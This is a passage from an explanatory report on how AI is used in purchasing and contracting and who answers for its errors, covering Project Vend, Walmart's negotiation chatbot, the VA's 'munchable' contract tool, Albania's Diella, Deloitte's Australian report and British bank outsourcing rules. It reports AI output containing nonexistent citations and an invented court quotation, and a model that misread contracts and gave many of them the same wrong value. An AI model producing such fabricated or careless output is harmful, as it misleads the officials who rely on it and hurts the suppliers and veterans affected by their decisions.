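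But the later checks depend on what the agent wrote. Suppose no manager had noticed the extra towels. The supplier delivers 15,000 and bills the hotel for $69,000. The centre finds that the orders, delivery record and invoices agree, so the finance employee pays. This comparison can't catch an order that was wrong from the start, though it would catch a supplier that delivered 14,000 towels and charged for 15,000. The centre assumes the hotel wanted the towels and the hotel assumes the centre checked, much as the two law firms in the Lacey case each relied on the other.

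Having a second agent approve decisions may not restore the safeguard. In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic gave its shopkeeping agent an AI manager to limit how much it gave away. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, both of which gave up all the revenue from a sale. The two agents ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. When an employee proposed fixing the price of a large amount of onions months in advance, both were ready to proceed until another employee told them that a 1958 federal law bans such contracts.

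Anthropic kept one older control that did not depend on the agents' judgement. The shopkeeper agent had no access to a payment interface, so it had to check with a human before buying anything. The shop was a small one in an office, where customers enjoyed trying to fool the agent, and a company's purchasing system may be harder to deceive. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to give an agent that approves purchases access to the bank account.

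The person who pays also needs information from outside the agent's records. At the hotel, the finance employee could compare the invoice with the housekeeping manager's original request, which would reveal the extra 9,000 towels. A monthly limit on total spending with each supplier would catch the split purchase. If a supplier is new or its bank details have changed, someone could call the supplier on a number that the agent didn't provide. But if the centre is paid for each invoice it clears, it has little reason to make that call unless the contract requires it.

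### Small suppliers with nobody to appeal to

Many small suppliers would otherwise be given a standard contract with no chance to negotiate, so a chatbot that can make concessions may be an improvement. Of the suppliers that Walmart interviewed after successful negotiations, 83% found the system easy to use, and they liked being able to make a counteroffer and take their time. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* later reported that about three-quarters of suppliers preferred the chatbot to a human.

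The 83% figure excludes the roughly 32 suppliers in the trial that reached no agreement. Several of those that took part would have preferred to negotiate face to face, and some disliked that the script didn't let them return to an earlier step. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* adds that suppliers want to compete on more than price. Those without an existing contract often suspect that they were included only to pressure the current supplier into a discount.

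The friendliness that helped agents in the competition may not protect a weak supplier either. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers who ran it, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that a side with very poor alternatives may stay at the table even if treated coldly. If the hotel buys 40% of the towel maker's output, its agent has little need to be pleasant and can insist on 30 more days to pay. On a $30,000 order, that delay is worth about $150 to the hotel and costs the towel maker about $440. A human buyer could make the same demand but might relent if the owner told her he couldn't pay his staff, whereas the agent will relent only if someone has listed late wages as a reason for an exception.

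The towel maker has little legal recourse if it simply loses the contract. A private company generally needs no reason to choose another supplier, whereas a refused borrower can ask for the reasons and a losing bidder for a public contract can usually challenge the award. The EU's rules on automated decisions protect individuals rather than companies, and choosing suppliers isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. EU law generally limits payment terms between businesses to 60 days, but the parties can expressly agree to a longer period if it isn't grossly unfair, and clicking "accept" on 90-day terms counts as express agreement.

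The hotel could provide an appeal itself at little cost by naming a buyer who can reopen a negotiation and telling each losing supplier whether it lost on price, delivery or a late reply. Some suppliers would only ask for more money, but the buyer might also learn that the agent had rejected the towel maker for missing a delivery in March, when the hotel's own warehouse was closed.

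## AI in government purchasing and contract cancellation

Governments spend taxpayers' money and are the largest customer in many markets, so the law gives their suppliers rights that companies selling to private buyers lack. For example, a public hospital usually has to explain why it rejected a towel supplier, while a hotel doesn't.

Suppose a public hospital in the EU invites tenders for towels and announces that price will count for 40% and quality for 60%. The towel maker offers €4.95 a towel and a competitor €5.20. A model reads both tenders and proposes quality scores of 72 and 78 out of 100, which a panel of hospital staff adopts. The cheaper tender gets all 40 points for price and the other a proportionate share:

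| | Price | Quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towel maker | 40.0 | 43.2 | 83.2 |
| Competitor | 38.1 | 46.8 | 84.9 |

If the model missed a durability certificate worth three more quality points, the towel maker should have won by about a tenth of a point.

The hospital must treat bidders equally and judge them by the criteria it announced. If an AI agent favours the first offer to arrive, a private buyer may lose money, but the hospital would be breaking the law. The hospital must also give losing bidders its reasons, and normally has to wait at least ten days before signing so that they can challenge the award. Britain requires buyers to summarise in writing how they assessed each tender, then wait eight working days before signing. A company that loses a US federal contract can often get a debriefing and may file a protest.

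Companies have much less protection once a contract is running. US federal contracts typically let an agency end them "for convenience" when this is in the government's interest, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Agencies reported terminating nearly 40,000 contracts in fiscal year 2024. American courts rarely overturn a termination for convenience unless the company can prove bad faith or a clear abuse of discretion. The best-documented use of AI in government purchasing involved contracts that were already running.

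### How a model labelled veterans' contracts "munchable"

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs 170 hospitals and buys goods and services as varied as wheelchairs and landscaping. In February 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to review their contracts within 30 days, with help from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group then led by Elon Musk. According to The Spokesman-Review, DOGE wanted the VA to cut 10% of its $67 billion in contracts.

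Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of health care or government, joined the VA for DOGE on 17 March. He finished the first version of an AI tool the next day. His own account, *DOGE Days*, describes a short script that extracted the text of each contract, asked a language model whether the VA might cancel it, and put the flagged contracts in a spreadsheet for people to review. He called the flagged contracts "munchable".

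The investigative news organisation ProPublica obtained the code and the list of flagged contracts from a source. Its reporters then looked up contracts on public websites and spoke to people who knew what the contractors did, according to GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts*. Lavingia had also published a version of the code, so outsiders know far more about this tool than about most of the models described above.

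The script gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each document. ProPublica puts that at about 2,500 words, though 1,700 is probably closer for ordinary English. The opening pages of a federal contract are mostly summary, and the details of the work often come later. Lavingia said he had to use an older OpenAI model because the VA already had a contract for it.

The model processed this text twice, first to extract facts such as the supplier's name and the contract's value, and then to decide whether the contract was munchable. Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, a reprint of ProPublica's analysis, includes the instructions for sorting contracts by their distance from patients. Level 0 was direct patient care, such as a bedside nurse, and level 1 was "necessary consultants" whose work VA staff could not do. The model was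 to classify neither as munchable. Anything "multiple layers removed from veterans care" was munchable, as was any service that employees could easily take over.

Lavingia listed services that he thought VA staff could easily take over, such as video production, call centres and basic IT support. But he did not define a layer or tell the model which services the law required or what hospitals needed in order to function. He also added long lists of exceptions, which the model applied badly:

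| Relevant instruction | Contract that the model flagged | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Spare the maintenance of critical medical equipment | Upkeep of ceiling lifts that move patients | No evidence of direct clinical support |
| Spare audits of medical billing and coding | Work to keep medical records and billing accurate | Essential, but only a "soft service" |
| Cut work that employees could easily do | Internet service for VA offices | Far from patient care, and staff could probably provide it |

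A more basic flaw in the ceiling-lift case is that the model wrote "not found" for every fact it was supposed to extract, then treated the contract as one for administrative support. A contract could therefore end up on the list because its first pages were uninformative. A third label for contracts the model could not classify would have let a person read those first.

Lavingia and his colleagues seem to have corrected the tool only when it missed contracts they wanted flagged. One part of the prompt listed clarifications "based on past analysis errors", and ProPublica found that all of them addressed contracts the model had failed to flag. Lavingia thought the clarifications probably came from a session in which someone at DOGE complained that the script wasn't aggressive enough. Correcting only missed flags tends to make a model flag more and more contracts, including necessary ones.

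The model labeled more than 500 contracts "munchable", meaning they could be canceled, on the grounds that VA employees could do the work. At the time, the VA had a hiring freeze and planned to cut about 80,000 jobs. Lavingia conceded that outside companies might be better suited to some of this work.

### Contracts worth $34 million each

The model assigned a value of $34 million to each of about 1,100 contracts, some worth as little as $35,000. It sometimes read an outdated version of a contract or picked an irrelevant number from the page. The correct values were available in public databases, so the tool did not need a language model to find them.

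A reviewer could have found this error without opening any contracts. At $34 million each, 1,100 contracts would be worth $37.4 billion. In a March press release, the VA (2025) valued its nearly 90,000 contracts at a little over $67 billion in total, so about 1% of them would have accounted for more than half of that value.

Lavingia said that VA staff later corrected the values. That may be true of the tool's list, but the department made similar mistakes on other lists. The list it gave Congress in May 2025 valued a management support contract at $44.8 billion, when the federal database showed about $85 million, according to *VA Shuffles Money from Canceled Contracts* (2025). The VA's inspector general found another entry of more than $21 billion for a contract action worth $74 million. Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026) reports that the inspector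 general blamed a faulty dashboard and officials who didn't know contracting terms. There is no evidence that the AI tool caused either error, but reviewers who missed a mistaken $21 billion entry can't be relied on to catch a model's mistaken $34 million entries.

### Who reviewed the flags and what the VA cancelled

Lavingia says he gave VA employees a list with the "munchable" contracts at the top, and that nobody ended a contract "without human review". VA press secretary Pete Kasperowicz said contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. He called the exercise a "commonsense precedent" and said the VA would not cancel services to veterans, or work it could not do itself, without a contingency plan. Many people inside the VA told ProPublica that they could not tell who made the final decisions.

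The evidence about how staff reviewed contracts comes mostly from the weeks before the tool existed. An internal email limited the case for keeping a contract to one sentence of at most 255 characters. On 21 February 2025, officials received 1,049 contract actions and had less than 11 hours to review them, get senior managers' approval and report back. A manager responsible for a tenth of them would have had about six minutes for each. The head of the VA's category management office told the inspector general that when some offices missed the deadline, senior advisers and DOGE representatives ordered the terminations to go ahead anyway.

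An outside check worked better. A letter from two members of the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs (2025) describes how a list of more than 870 planned contract cancellations, including suicide prevention and radiology services, leaked to Congress and the press in February. The VA paused some of them and in early March announced 585 cancellations instead. The VA said its experts had been free to stop any cancellation that would hurt veterans, but the senators wrote that it had offered no evidence for its assurances.

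The number of contracts the VA cancelled because of the AI tool is unknown. The tool flagged more than 2,000, and ProPublica found that at least two dozen of these had been cancelled. They included contracts for maintenance of a gene sequencing device used in cancer research, blood sample analysis and tools for improving nursing care. The overlap is weak evidence that the flags caused the cancellations. The VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 of its roughly 90,000 contracts, or about one in 150, so 2,000 contracts picked at random would have included about 13 cancelled ones. This comparison is crude, since two dozen is a minimum and the flagged and cancelled contracts were probably both concentrated in services. The VA had also announced its 585 cancellations two weeks before Lavingia wrote any code.

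The senators asked the inspector general to investigate the AI's role, among other things. The resulting September 2026 report found that the VA had terminated 435 contracts worth about $1.1 billion. Oliverio (2026), in *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds*, compares this with the $120.9 billion the department first reported. The inspector general also reviewed 1,775 other contract actions, which the VA had either reinstated or never terminated for convenience, according to Mordowanec (2026), in *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year*. Many had ended as planned, including orders for prosthetics and wheelchair ramps. One official said that DOGE representatives "wanted to claim credit for any contracts that ended".

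The inspector general also found that the VA had generally followed the rules for terminating contracts (Heckman, *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews*, 2026). This offers limited reassurance because the rules mostly concern procedure. The contracting officer must give written notice, and the company generally has up to a year to propose a settlement (GAO, *DHS Contracts*, 2026). An officer can meet these requirements even after a model has misread the contract. Of the 267 terminated VA contracts that reached a settlement, 150 cost the government nothing and the other 117 cost about $10.6 million in total, or roughly $90,000 each on average.

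Everyone in this chain could say that someone else had decided. Lavingia told ProPublica that he would never recommend running his code and acting on its output. He also wrote that DOGE had no direct authority and that agency heads were wise to let it be the "fall guy" for unpopular decisions. The VA attributed the decisions to reviewers it did not name. After Lavingia published the code, some contractors wrote to him to ask why the VA had cut their contracts, and they may well have learned more from his prompt than from the official notice.

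### Decisions that only officials may make

American law defines an "inherently governmental function" as one so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform it. The Federal Acquisition Regulation has long listed examples, including deciding what the government will buy, awarding contracts and terminating them. A contractor may gather information or recommend an option, but an official must make the decision.

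OFPP Policy Letter 11-01, issued by the White House in 2011, limits how far contractors can shape officials' decisions. Officials must be able to override the contractor, and the contractor's work must not be so extensive, or so close to the final product, that it leaves them nothing real to decide. Agencies must also monitor work near this limit more closely. In a review of VA service contracts, GAO found that the department had not ensured it had enough staff to oversee this kind of work.

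The rule did not stop Lavingia, because he was a federal employee, though his salary was $0. It restricts who may perform a function and does not directly address the software an employee uses. If a consulting firm had run the same script and VA managers had approved its list unread, the department would probably have broken the rule. An official who approves the output of the department's own model unread exercises no more judgement than those managers would have, but the rule's wording doesn't clearly cover that case. Agencies could close the gap by applying the 2011 test to models too. They would then have to show that officials had enough time and information to reject a recommendation, which would have been hard to show for the 1,049 contract actions of 21 February.

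### Albania's AI minister

Albania appeared to go much further in September 2025, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a cabinet member responsible for public procurement. He promised that it would gradually take over tender decisions and make them free of corruption. Diella had begun the year as an assistant on the government's online portal, helping people find services and obtain official documents. The national information society agency, AKSHI, had built it with Microsoft.

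A human politician is legally responsible for Diella, because the president's decree put Rama in charge of setting up and running the virtual minister. The government did not explain at the time how officials would oversee Diella's work on tenders. Diella's record of helping citizens obtain certificates through the portal is no evidence that it can judge whether a construction company can finish a road, which is a very different task.

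In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors accused AKSHI's director and her deputy of rigging tenders, and a court placed both under house arrest. The allegations concerned the agency's own purchasing, not any decision by Diella. But they exposed a weakness in Rama's promise, because the people who write a model's criteria, choose its data or decide which tenders it receives can be bribed even though the model cannot. If they favour one company, the model will apply their preference to every tender, and the result may look more impartial than a corrupt official's choice.

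### Deloitte's refund to Australia

A government may also unknowingly buy AI output that contains mistakes. Australia's employment department paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the department published the report in 2025, Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

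In October the department published a corrected version that omitted the quotation and had over a dozen fewer references. It also disclosed that Deloitte had used an OpenAI model for part of the work. Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

Liability was simple here because the department had one contract with one firm and could ask for money back. Accountability was weaker, because a reader with no part in the contract found errors that both Deloitte's staff and the department's had missed, much as two law firms missed the invented cases in the Lacey brief. The department's reply also leaves open what role the false sources played. Either the recommendations didn't depend on them, in which case they served no purpose, or someone needed to reconsider the recommendations. A buyer could avoid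 this by asking the consultant to link each recommendation to its evidence and opening a few of the links before paying.

### What governments require when AI is involved

Two White House memoranda set rules for how US federal agencies buy AI. M-25-22, issued in April 2025, requires new contracts to bar vendors from training their models on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent, and to protect the agency's ability to move its data and switch suppliers. It also directs agencies to consider requiring suppliers to disclose AI that the agency did not expect them to use, which is the situation the Australian department faced. M-26-04, issued in December 2025, covers large language models. It requires terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality, and documents that describe the model and its acceptable uses.

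None of this would necessarily have improved the munchable tool. The VA already had a contract for the model, and the worst faults were in a prompt that its own employee wrote. Terms for buying AI can give an agency the vendor's documentation, but they don't require anyone to test how the agency then uses the model.

Under the British government's guidance PPN 017, public buyers may ask bidders whether they used AI to write their tenders. The guidance suggests asking for information only and not scoring the answer. A bidder therefore has to disclose its use of AI only if the buyer asks. EU procurement law also has no general duty to disclose AI use.

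The towel maker, by contrast, needs to know whether the hospital used AI to judge its tender. British central government departments must publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, but these records describe the tools in general, not their use in particular tenders. The EU's AI Act also doesn't treat choosing suppliers as high-risk, so the hospital could adopt the model's scores and send the towel maker a letter in the panel's name without mentioning AI.

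### Whether a losing bidder can see the model's reasons

The ordinary duty to give reasons already helps bidders challenge some errors. If the hospital writes that the tender contained no evidence of durability, the towel maker can point to the certificate on page 14 without knowing whether a person or a model overlooked it. If the reason were vague, such as "less convincing on quality", the towel maker wouldn't know what the hospital had found lacking.

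The panel's reasons are much less useful if the model has a preference the panel doesn't know about, for example for longer tenders or for whichever one it reads first. To find such a preference, the bidder would need the prompt, the model's output or a new test, and whether it has a right to these is unsettled. In TNS Dimarso (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a buyer need not tell bidders its detailed scoring method in advance, but the method must not change the announced criteria or their weights, and the buyer should in principle fix it before opening the tenders. A prompt is arguably part of that method. If the hospital saw the first results and then told the model to be stricter about durability, as DOGE staff apparently adjusted theirs to flag more contracts, the towel maker would have a good argument that the hospital had broken the rules.

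A US protest can disclose more of the agency's file. The agency must hand over the relevant evaluation documents, and a protective order can let a bidder's outside lawyers read material that the bidder may not see. These documents will include an AI model's output only if the agency kept it and treats it as part of the evaluation. The agency may argue that the output was only a draft and that the panel's final report contains all the reasons that matter. A court should be sceptical of that argument when the two texts are nearly identical.

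No widely reported ruling from 2025 or 2026 has decided whether a losing bidder can obtain the reasons for a model's decision. The disputes that were decided concerned other questions. In September 2025 GAO, which also hears bid protests, dismissed a protest by Oready, a company that had repeatedly cited nonexistent decisions. In Percipient.ai v. United States, a federal appeals court ruled in August 2025 that an AI company could not sue over an intelligence agency's failure to consider its product, because it had not bid on the main contract and could not have done so. Under that ruling, a subcontractor in a long chain may lose business through an agency's error and have no right to challenge it.

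A court could often settle a dispute like the towel maker's without making the hospital publish its prompt. It could order the hospital to rerun the same version of the model with the tenders in reverse order, then with the certificate marked, and tell both sides how the scores changed. The competitor's confidential details would stay with the hospital. Since the towel maker lost by 1.7 points, a three-point rise in its quality score would change the winner.

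## How outsourcing rules and contracts divide responsibility

The towel maker can complain to the hospital about its score even if a vendor's model proposed the score, because the hospital awarded the contract. Financial regulators similarly let a bank hand work to another company, but the bank remains responsible to them and to its customers for the result. The bank's contracts determine how much of the cost of a bad result it can recover from the companies that did the work, which is often very little.

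### What regulators expect of a bank

Large British banks have two main regulators, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). The PRA is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness. Under its 2021 policy on outsourcing, a bank must identify the outside services whose failure could seriously harm it and notify the PRA before signing a contract for one. The bank must also obtain the right to inspect the contractor and plan how it would move the work elsewhere.

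The Senior Managers regime, which has covered banks since 2016, makes named people responsible as well. Each senior manager has a written statement of the areas they run. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulators can penalise the manager only by showing that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over the bank's disastrous move to a new computer system in 2018. TSB had outsourced much of the work to a company in its own group, and Abarca had not made sure the company was ready.

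The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that Britain has no regulations written specifically for AI, so the FCA and PRA supervise its use in finance under their existing principles. The regulators have not created a separate senior manager role for AI.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, also leaves financial firms fully responsible for technology they buy. They must keep a register of their technology contracts, and contracts for important functions must include inspection rights and an exit plan. These rules add to the list of anti-money-laundering tasks that a bank may not outsource at all. DORA also lets EU authorities directly oversee the most important technology suppliers. In November 2025 they named 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the Indian outsourcing company Tata Consultancy Services,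 but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

In the United States, the federal banking agencies' joint 2023 guidance says much the same about responsibility and covers a contractor relationship from planning to termination. It isn't binding law, but examiners use it. An older law, the Bank Service Company Act, lets the agencies examine many of a bank's contractors directly.

Separate American guidance on models, issued in 2011, expected banks to validate vendors' models as well as their own, even if a vendor kept the workings secret. The agencies replaced it in 2026 with guidance that gives banks more freedom to match their checks to the risk but excludes generative and agentic AI. The new guidance therefore covers a conventional credit-scoring model but not an AI agent that summarises money-laundering alerts, although the agent's errors are harder to predict. If an outside company supplies the agent,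 the 2023 guidance on third parties still applies.

### Raphaels Bank's Christmas Eve outage

Raphaels was a small British bank with about 5.3 million prepaid cards in issue by 2016. For each card scheme it hired a programme manager, a company that marketed the cards and dealt with customers. The programme manager hired a card processor, whose computers approved or declined each payment on the bank's behalf. Raphaels had to approve the choice of processor but had no part in setting the service levels in the processor's contract. No AI was involved, but the division of work resembles the chain that blocked the importer's payment.

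At 4.22 a.m. on 24 December 2015, two of the processor's seven databases failed, which stopped it from approving payments on three card schemes for more than eight hours. According to the FCA's 2019 final notice, the processor had a backup data centre, but under its recovery plan staff could switch to it only if all seven databases were down. They had to build a standby system by hand, which took over seven hours, although the bank's target for recovery was four. The processor's client alert system depended on the failed databases, so it sent no alerts. Staff told the programme managers at 7.15, and Raphaels learned of the problem from two of those managers at 9.00.

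By then it was the last shopping day before Christmas. The outage left 3,367 customers unable to use their cards and blocked 5,356 payments worth £558,400. The worst-affected scheme was used to pay seasonal workers their weekly wages.

Raphaels had received two warnings. In April 2014 a smaller outage at the same processor had affected 57 customers, and the bank never investigated the cause. That year someone at the bank also read the processor's recovery plan and noted that it didn't cover an ordinary system failure. The FCA found no evidence that anyone followed this up. The bank's questionnaire about recovery plans had no questions about sub-contractors, and none of the three programme managers had completed it.

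The FCA fined Raphaels £775,100. With the PRA's penalty, the total was about £1.9 million, according to the Bank of England's *FCA and PRA jointly fine Raphaels Bank £1.89m for outsourcing failings*. The FCA started from 10% of the £9.6 million the card schemes had earned over the period. It raised that figure by 15%, partly because the PRA had fined Raphaels for poor control of outsourcing six weeks before the outage, and then cut the result by 30% because the bank settled early.

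The regulators could hold Raphaels responsible for the outsourced work without deciding how much of the fault lay with the processor or the programme managers, and the FCA's notice names none of them. The penalties came almost three and a half years after the outage and totalled about £560 for each person affected, but none of the money went to the customers. Raphaels never checked whether customers had lost money and offered them no redress.

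The customers noticed the outage immediately. If a vendor's model had instead begun to decline slightly more legitimate payments each week, a customer would have seen only one puzzling refusal, and the bank might have taken months to connect the refusals.

### What a contract can promise

Raphaels' contracts required recovery within four hours and a system with no single point of failure. These were good terms, but the bank did not check whether the processor could meet them. AI contracts have the same weakness, and several of their standard clauses work poorly for models.

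A warranty is a promise about a product, and the buyer can claim damages if the seller breaks that promise. Software vendors usually warrant that a product will work as its documentation describes. If the documentation gives no error rate, a model that wrongly assesses 400 of 10,000 payments may not breach the warranty. A more useful warranty would limit the share of payments the model can wrongly block on a test set agreed by both companies.

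Audit rights let the bank or its regulator inspect the supplier. A visit to a data centre can show whether the site is secure and the backups run, but not why a model gave a particular score. To find that out, the bank needs the right to submit its own test cases and see how much each factor contributed to the result. Large suppliers often offer an independent auditor's certificate instead. This is reasonable for security, since a supplier's many client banks can't all inspect the same site, but these certificates rarely cover how accurate a model is for a particular bank's customers.

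The contract may also require the bank's consent before the contractor passes work to another company. A weaker clause gives the bank 30 days to object and treats silence as consent. If the bank objects, its only remedy may be to end the contract, which helps little if replacing the contractor takes a year.

The most important clause for AI may be the one that lets the vendor change its model. Suppose a bank monitors 50,000 payments a day and blocks those that the vendor's model scores above 85. At first, 2% of payments score that high, so the bank blocks 1,000 a day. Then the vendor releases an update that produces slightly higher scores, and the share rises to 3%. The bank now blocks 1,500 payments a day without having changed its threshold. To catch this before it affects customers, the bank needs advance notice and time to run both versions on the same payments. It can also ask to keep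 the old version, but vendors eventually stop supporting old models.

### A £5 million loss and two caps

Suppose the vendor gives no notice, and the bank takes 80 days to trace the problem. By then it has wrongly blocked 40,000 extra payments. For each one, it pays £75 in compensation and spends £50 on staff time to correct the error, so it loses £5 million in total.

The bank hired one contractor to provide both the scores and the analysts, and the contractor rented the model from the vendor. The bank's contract limits the contractor's liability to a year's fees, which is £500,000. The contractor's agreement with the vendor caps liability at £50,000.

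| Company | Pays out | Recovers | Final loss | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | £5,000,000 | £500,000 | £4,500,000 | 90% |
| Contractor | £500,000 | £50,000 | £450,000 | 9% |
| Vendor | £50,000 | £0 | £50,000 | 1% |

Even if both claims succeed, the vendor bears 1% of the loss, although its change caused it. The contractor may recover nothing if the vendor's terms allow the vendor to update the model at any time. The contractor may also argue to the bank that its own analysts followed the agreed procedure and that the bank chose the threshold.

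An indemnity can shift more of the cost. It is a promise to reimburse a particular kind of loss, often without proof of fault, and companies often agree to leave it outside the cap. AI vendors commonly offer one for copyright claims over a model's output, but that would not help the bank here. If the contractor had agreed to indemnify the bank for customer compensation, it would owe £3 million for that and another £500,000 towards the staff costs. The bank's loss would fall to £1.5 million. But the bank pays the contractor only £500,000 a year, and the contractor might go bankrupt before it could pay the full £3.5 million.

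English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable liability cap in a supplier's standard terms, but they are reluctant to release a large company from terms it negotiated. The bank also can't insure itself against FCA fines, because the FCA's rules prohibit it.

### Insurers that exclude AI

The contractor's insurance might not cover the £450,000. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Those policies mainly cover injuries and damaged property, so a wrongly blocked payment would more likely fall under professional liability insurance. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader AI exclusion for that kind of policy.

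If an exclusion covers any loss "arising from" the use of AI, adding a human reviewer may not restore the cover. The insurer can argue that the loss began with the model's score, even though an analyst confirmed it. A contractor whose staff review AI output all day could then have no cover for most of its business. Some insurers sell separate cover for AI errors, usually after testing the model. The test results could also help the bank, since the insurer has its own money at stake.

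A bank should therefore ask to see the contractor's insurance policy, including the exclusions, because a certificate could show £5 million of cover even if the policy excludes the errors the bank is most worried about.

### What borders add

Suppose the importer sues the bank in England, and the court wants to know what the analyst saw when she confirmed the block. She lives abroad, so an English court can't summon her. It can ask a court in her country to question her, but this may take months. If she works in the bank's captive centre, her managers can tell her to cooperate. If she works for a contractor, the bank has to rely on its contract with that company. If she has left her job, neither company has much influence over her.

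The FCA can demand documents and answers from the bank, but it usually needs a foreign authority's help to get them from someone abroad. An outsourcing company may have no financial regulator in its own country for the FCA to ask. The PRA and DORA therefore require contracts for important services to give the bank's regulators access to information. If the contractor breaks that promise, the bank can sue or end the contract, but it has no power to search the contractor's office.

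The evidence may also be hard to move across borders. China's Data Security Law prohibits companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement without official approval. India's central bank requires payment companies to store data on Indian payments in India. British and EU data protection law also restricts sending customers' data abroad, and letting a foreign contractor view a file on a screen can count as sending it. Some banks therefore have offshore reviewers work inside the bank's own systems, so the logs stay in the bank's home country and the bank can read them without the contractor's help.

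The English rule against unreasonable liability caps generally doesn't apply if English law governs the contract only because the companies chose it. A British bank can normally rely on the rule in a purely domestic contract, but two foreign companies further down the chain may not be able to, even if their contract says that English law applies.

### What Parliament and the Mills Review asked for

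In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised British regulators for a "wait and see" approach to AI. Its report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), made three main recommendations, which HFW's *AI in financial services* summarises as guidance on senior managers' accountability for harm caused by AI, stress tests designed for AI, and direct oversight of major AI and cloud providers. Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) adds that the committee wanted the guidance by the end of the year, including an explanation of how well senior managers need to understand the systems they oversee.

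British law already provided for the third recommendation. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if the supplier's failure could threaten the financial system, and regulators can then set rules for it. More than a year after the regime began, the Treasury had not designated any suppliers, according to CoinGeek's *UK AI approach in finance risks harm to consumers and systems*.

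According to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026), the FCA's reply pointed to work it had already done in its discussions with firms, its testing services and a 2024 paper on how existing rules apply to AI.

Sheldon Mills, whom the FCA's board had asked to examine AI in retail finance, gave a more detailed answer in July. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) distinguishes five roles for the human. An operator uses AI as a tool, and a collaborator works alongside it. In the third role, the human receives a recommendation from the AI, as a client does from a consultant, and makes the decision. An approver authorises actions that the AI has prepared, and an observer watches it act within limits. Mills thinks the Senior Managers regime works well for the first three roles but comes under strain with approvers and observers.

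On paper, the analyst who confirmed the importer's block made the decision, but in practice she was closer to an approver. A bank could therefore report that its reviewers make the decisions when they mainly approve what the system proposes. How often reviewers override the system and how long they spend on each case would be better evidence of their role than their job description.

No firm told Mills that the regime should change, but many wanted to know what "reasonable steps" would mean for more autonomous systems, and Mills recommended that the FCA explain this. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) notes that a firm that can't tell who would pay for an outside agent's mistake will probably demand human confirmation at every step. A bank might then add reviewers mainly to protect itself, even where they catch few errors.

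Mills also recommended that the FCA review within three to six months whether general-purpose AI models need to come under financial regulation. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* lists the possible results as new guidance, a request to the government to change the boundary of regulation, or no change. Kirk, Toms and colleagues (2026), in *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*, stress another conclusion, that the FCA can't keep supervising firms one by one when many of them depend on the same models.

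On 19 October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision and tests with firms. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* that the FCA sees a risk of "overreliance" on these providers. The FCA has also said that firms face a "challenge" in judging whether a supplier's use of AI fits their own approach to risk, according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance*.

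Lawyers disagree about how much the FCA's AI guidance helps. The law firm Latham & Watkins described it as a way to help firms apply the existing rules, in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). David Rundle, a partner at BCLP, thought it shed little light on what the regulator expects (Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026)). Managers may soon need to know what it expects, because Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the FCA has found problems at more than 200 firms and that lawyers expect enforcement to follow. If it does, the first contested case against a senior manager could do more to define "reasonable steps" than another set of examples.

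### Banks, law firms and purchasing departments

Few other organisations face anything like this pressure over their contractors.

| Organisation | Regulator | Licence to lose | Named individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| British bank | FCA and PRA | Yes | A senior manager for each main area |
| English law firm | SRA | Yes, the firm's and each solicitor's | The solicitor on the case and a compliance officer |
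| American law firm | Courts and state bars | Each lawyer's, but usually not the firm's | The lawyer who signs |
| Private purchasing department | None for ordinary purchases | No | Only if the company chooses one |
| US federal agency | Auditors and inspectors general, who can criticise it | No | A contracting officer |

Lawyers have personal duties of supervision, and those in England must also carry insurance, so a client who loses money has a realistic chance of compensation. But a law firm may know no more about its vendor's model than a bank does. It usually has less money for testing, and it has no equivalent of DORA that lists contract terms to demand.

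The hotel that accidentally bought 15,000 towels has none of these controls. If its agent treats suppliers badly, no regulator will ask which manager took reasonable steps. The hotel's main incentive to supervise the agent is the money it might lose, so it has more reason to prevent overpayments than to stop the agent from underpaying a small supplier. A contracting officer at a federal agency has a formal duty to decide, but the cancelled veterans' contracts showed that an officer's name on the paperwork doesn't prove the officer had time to read it.

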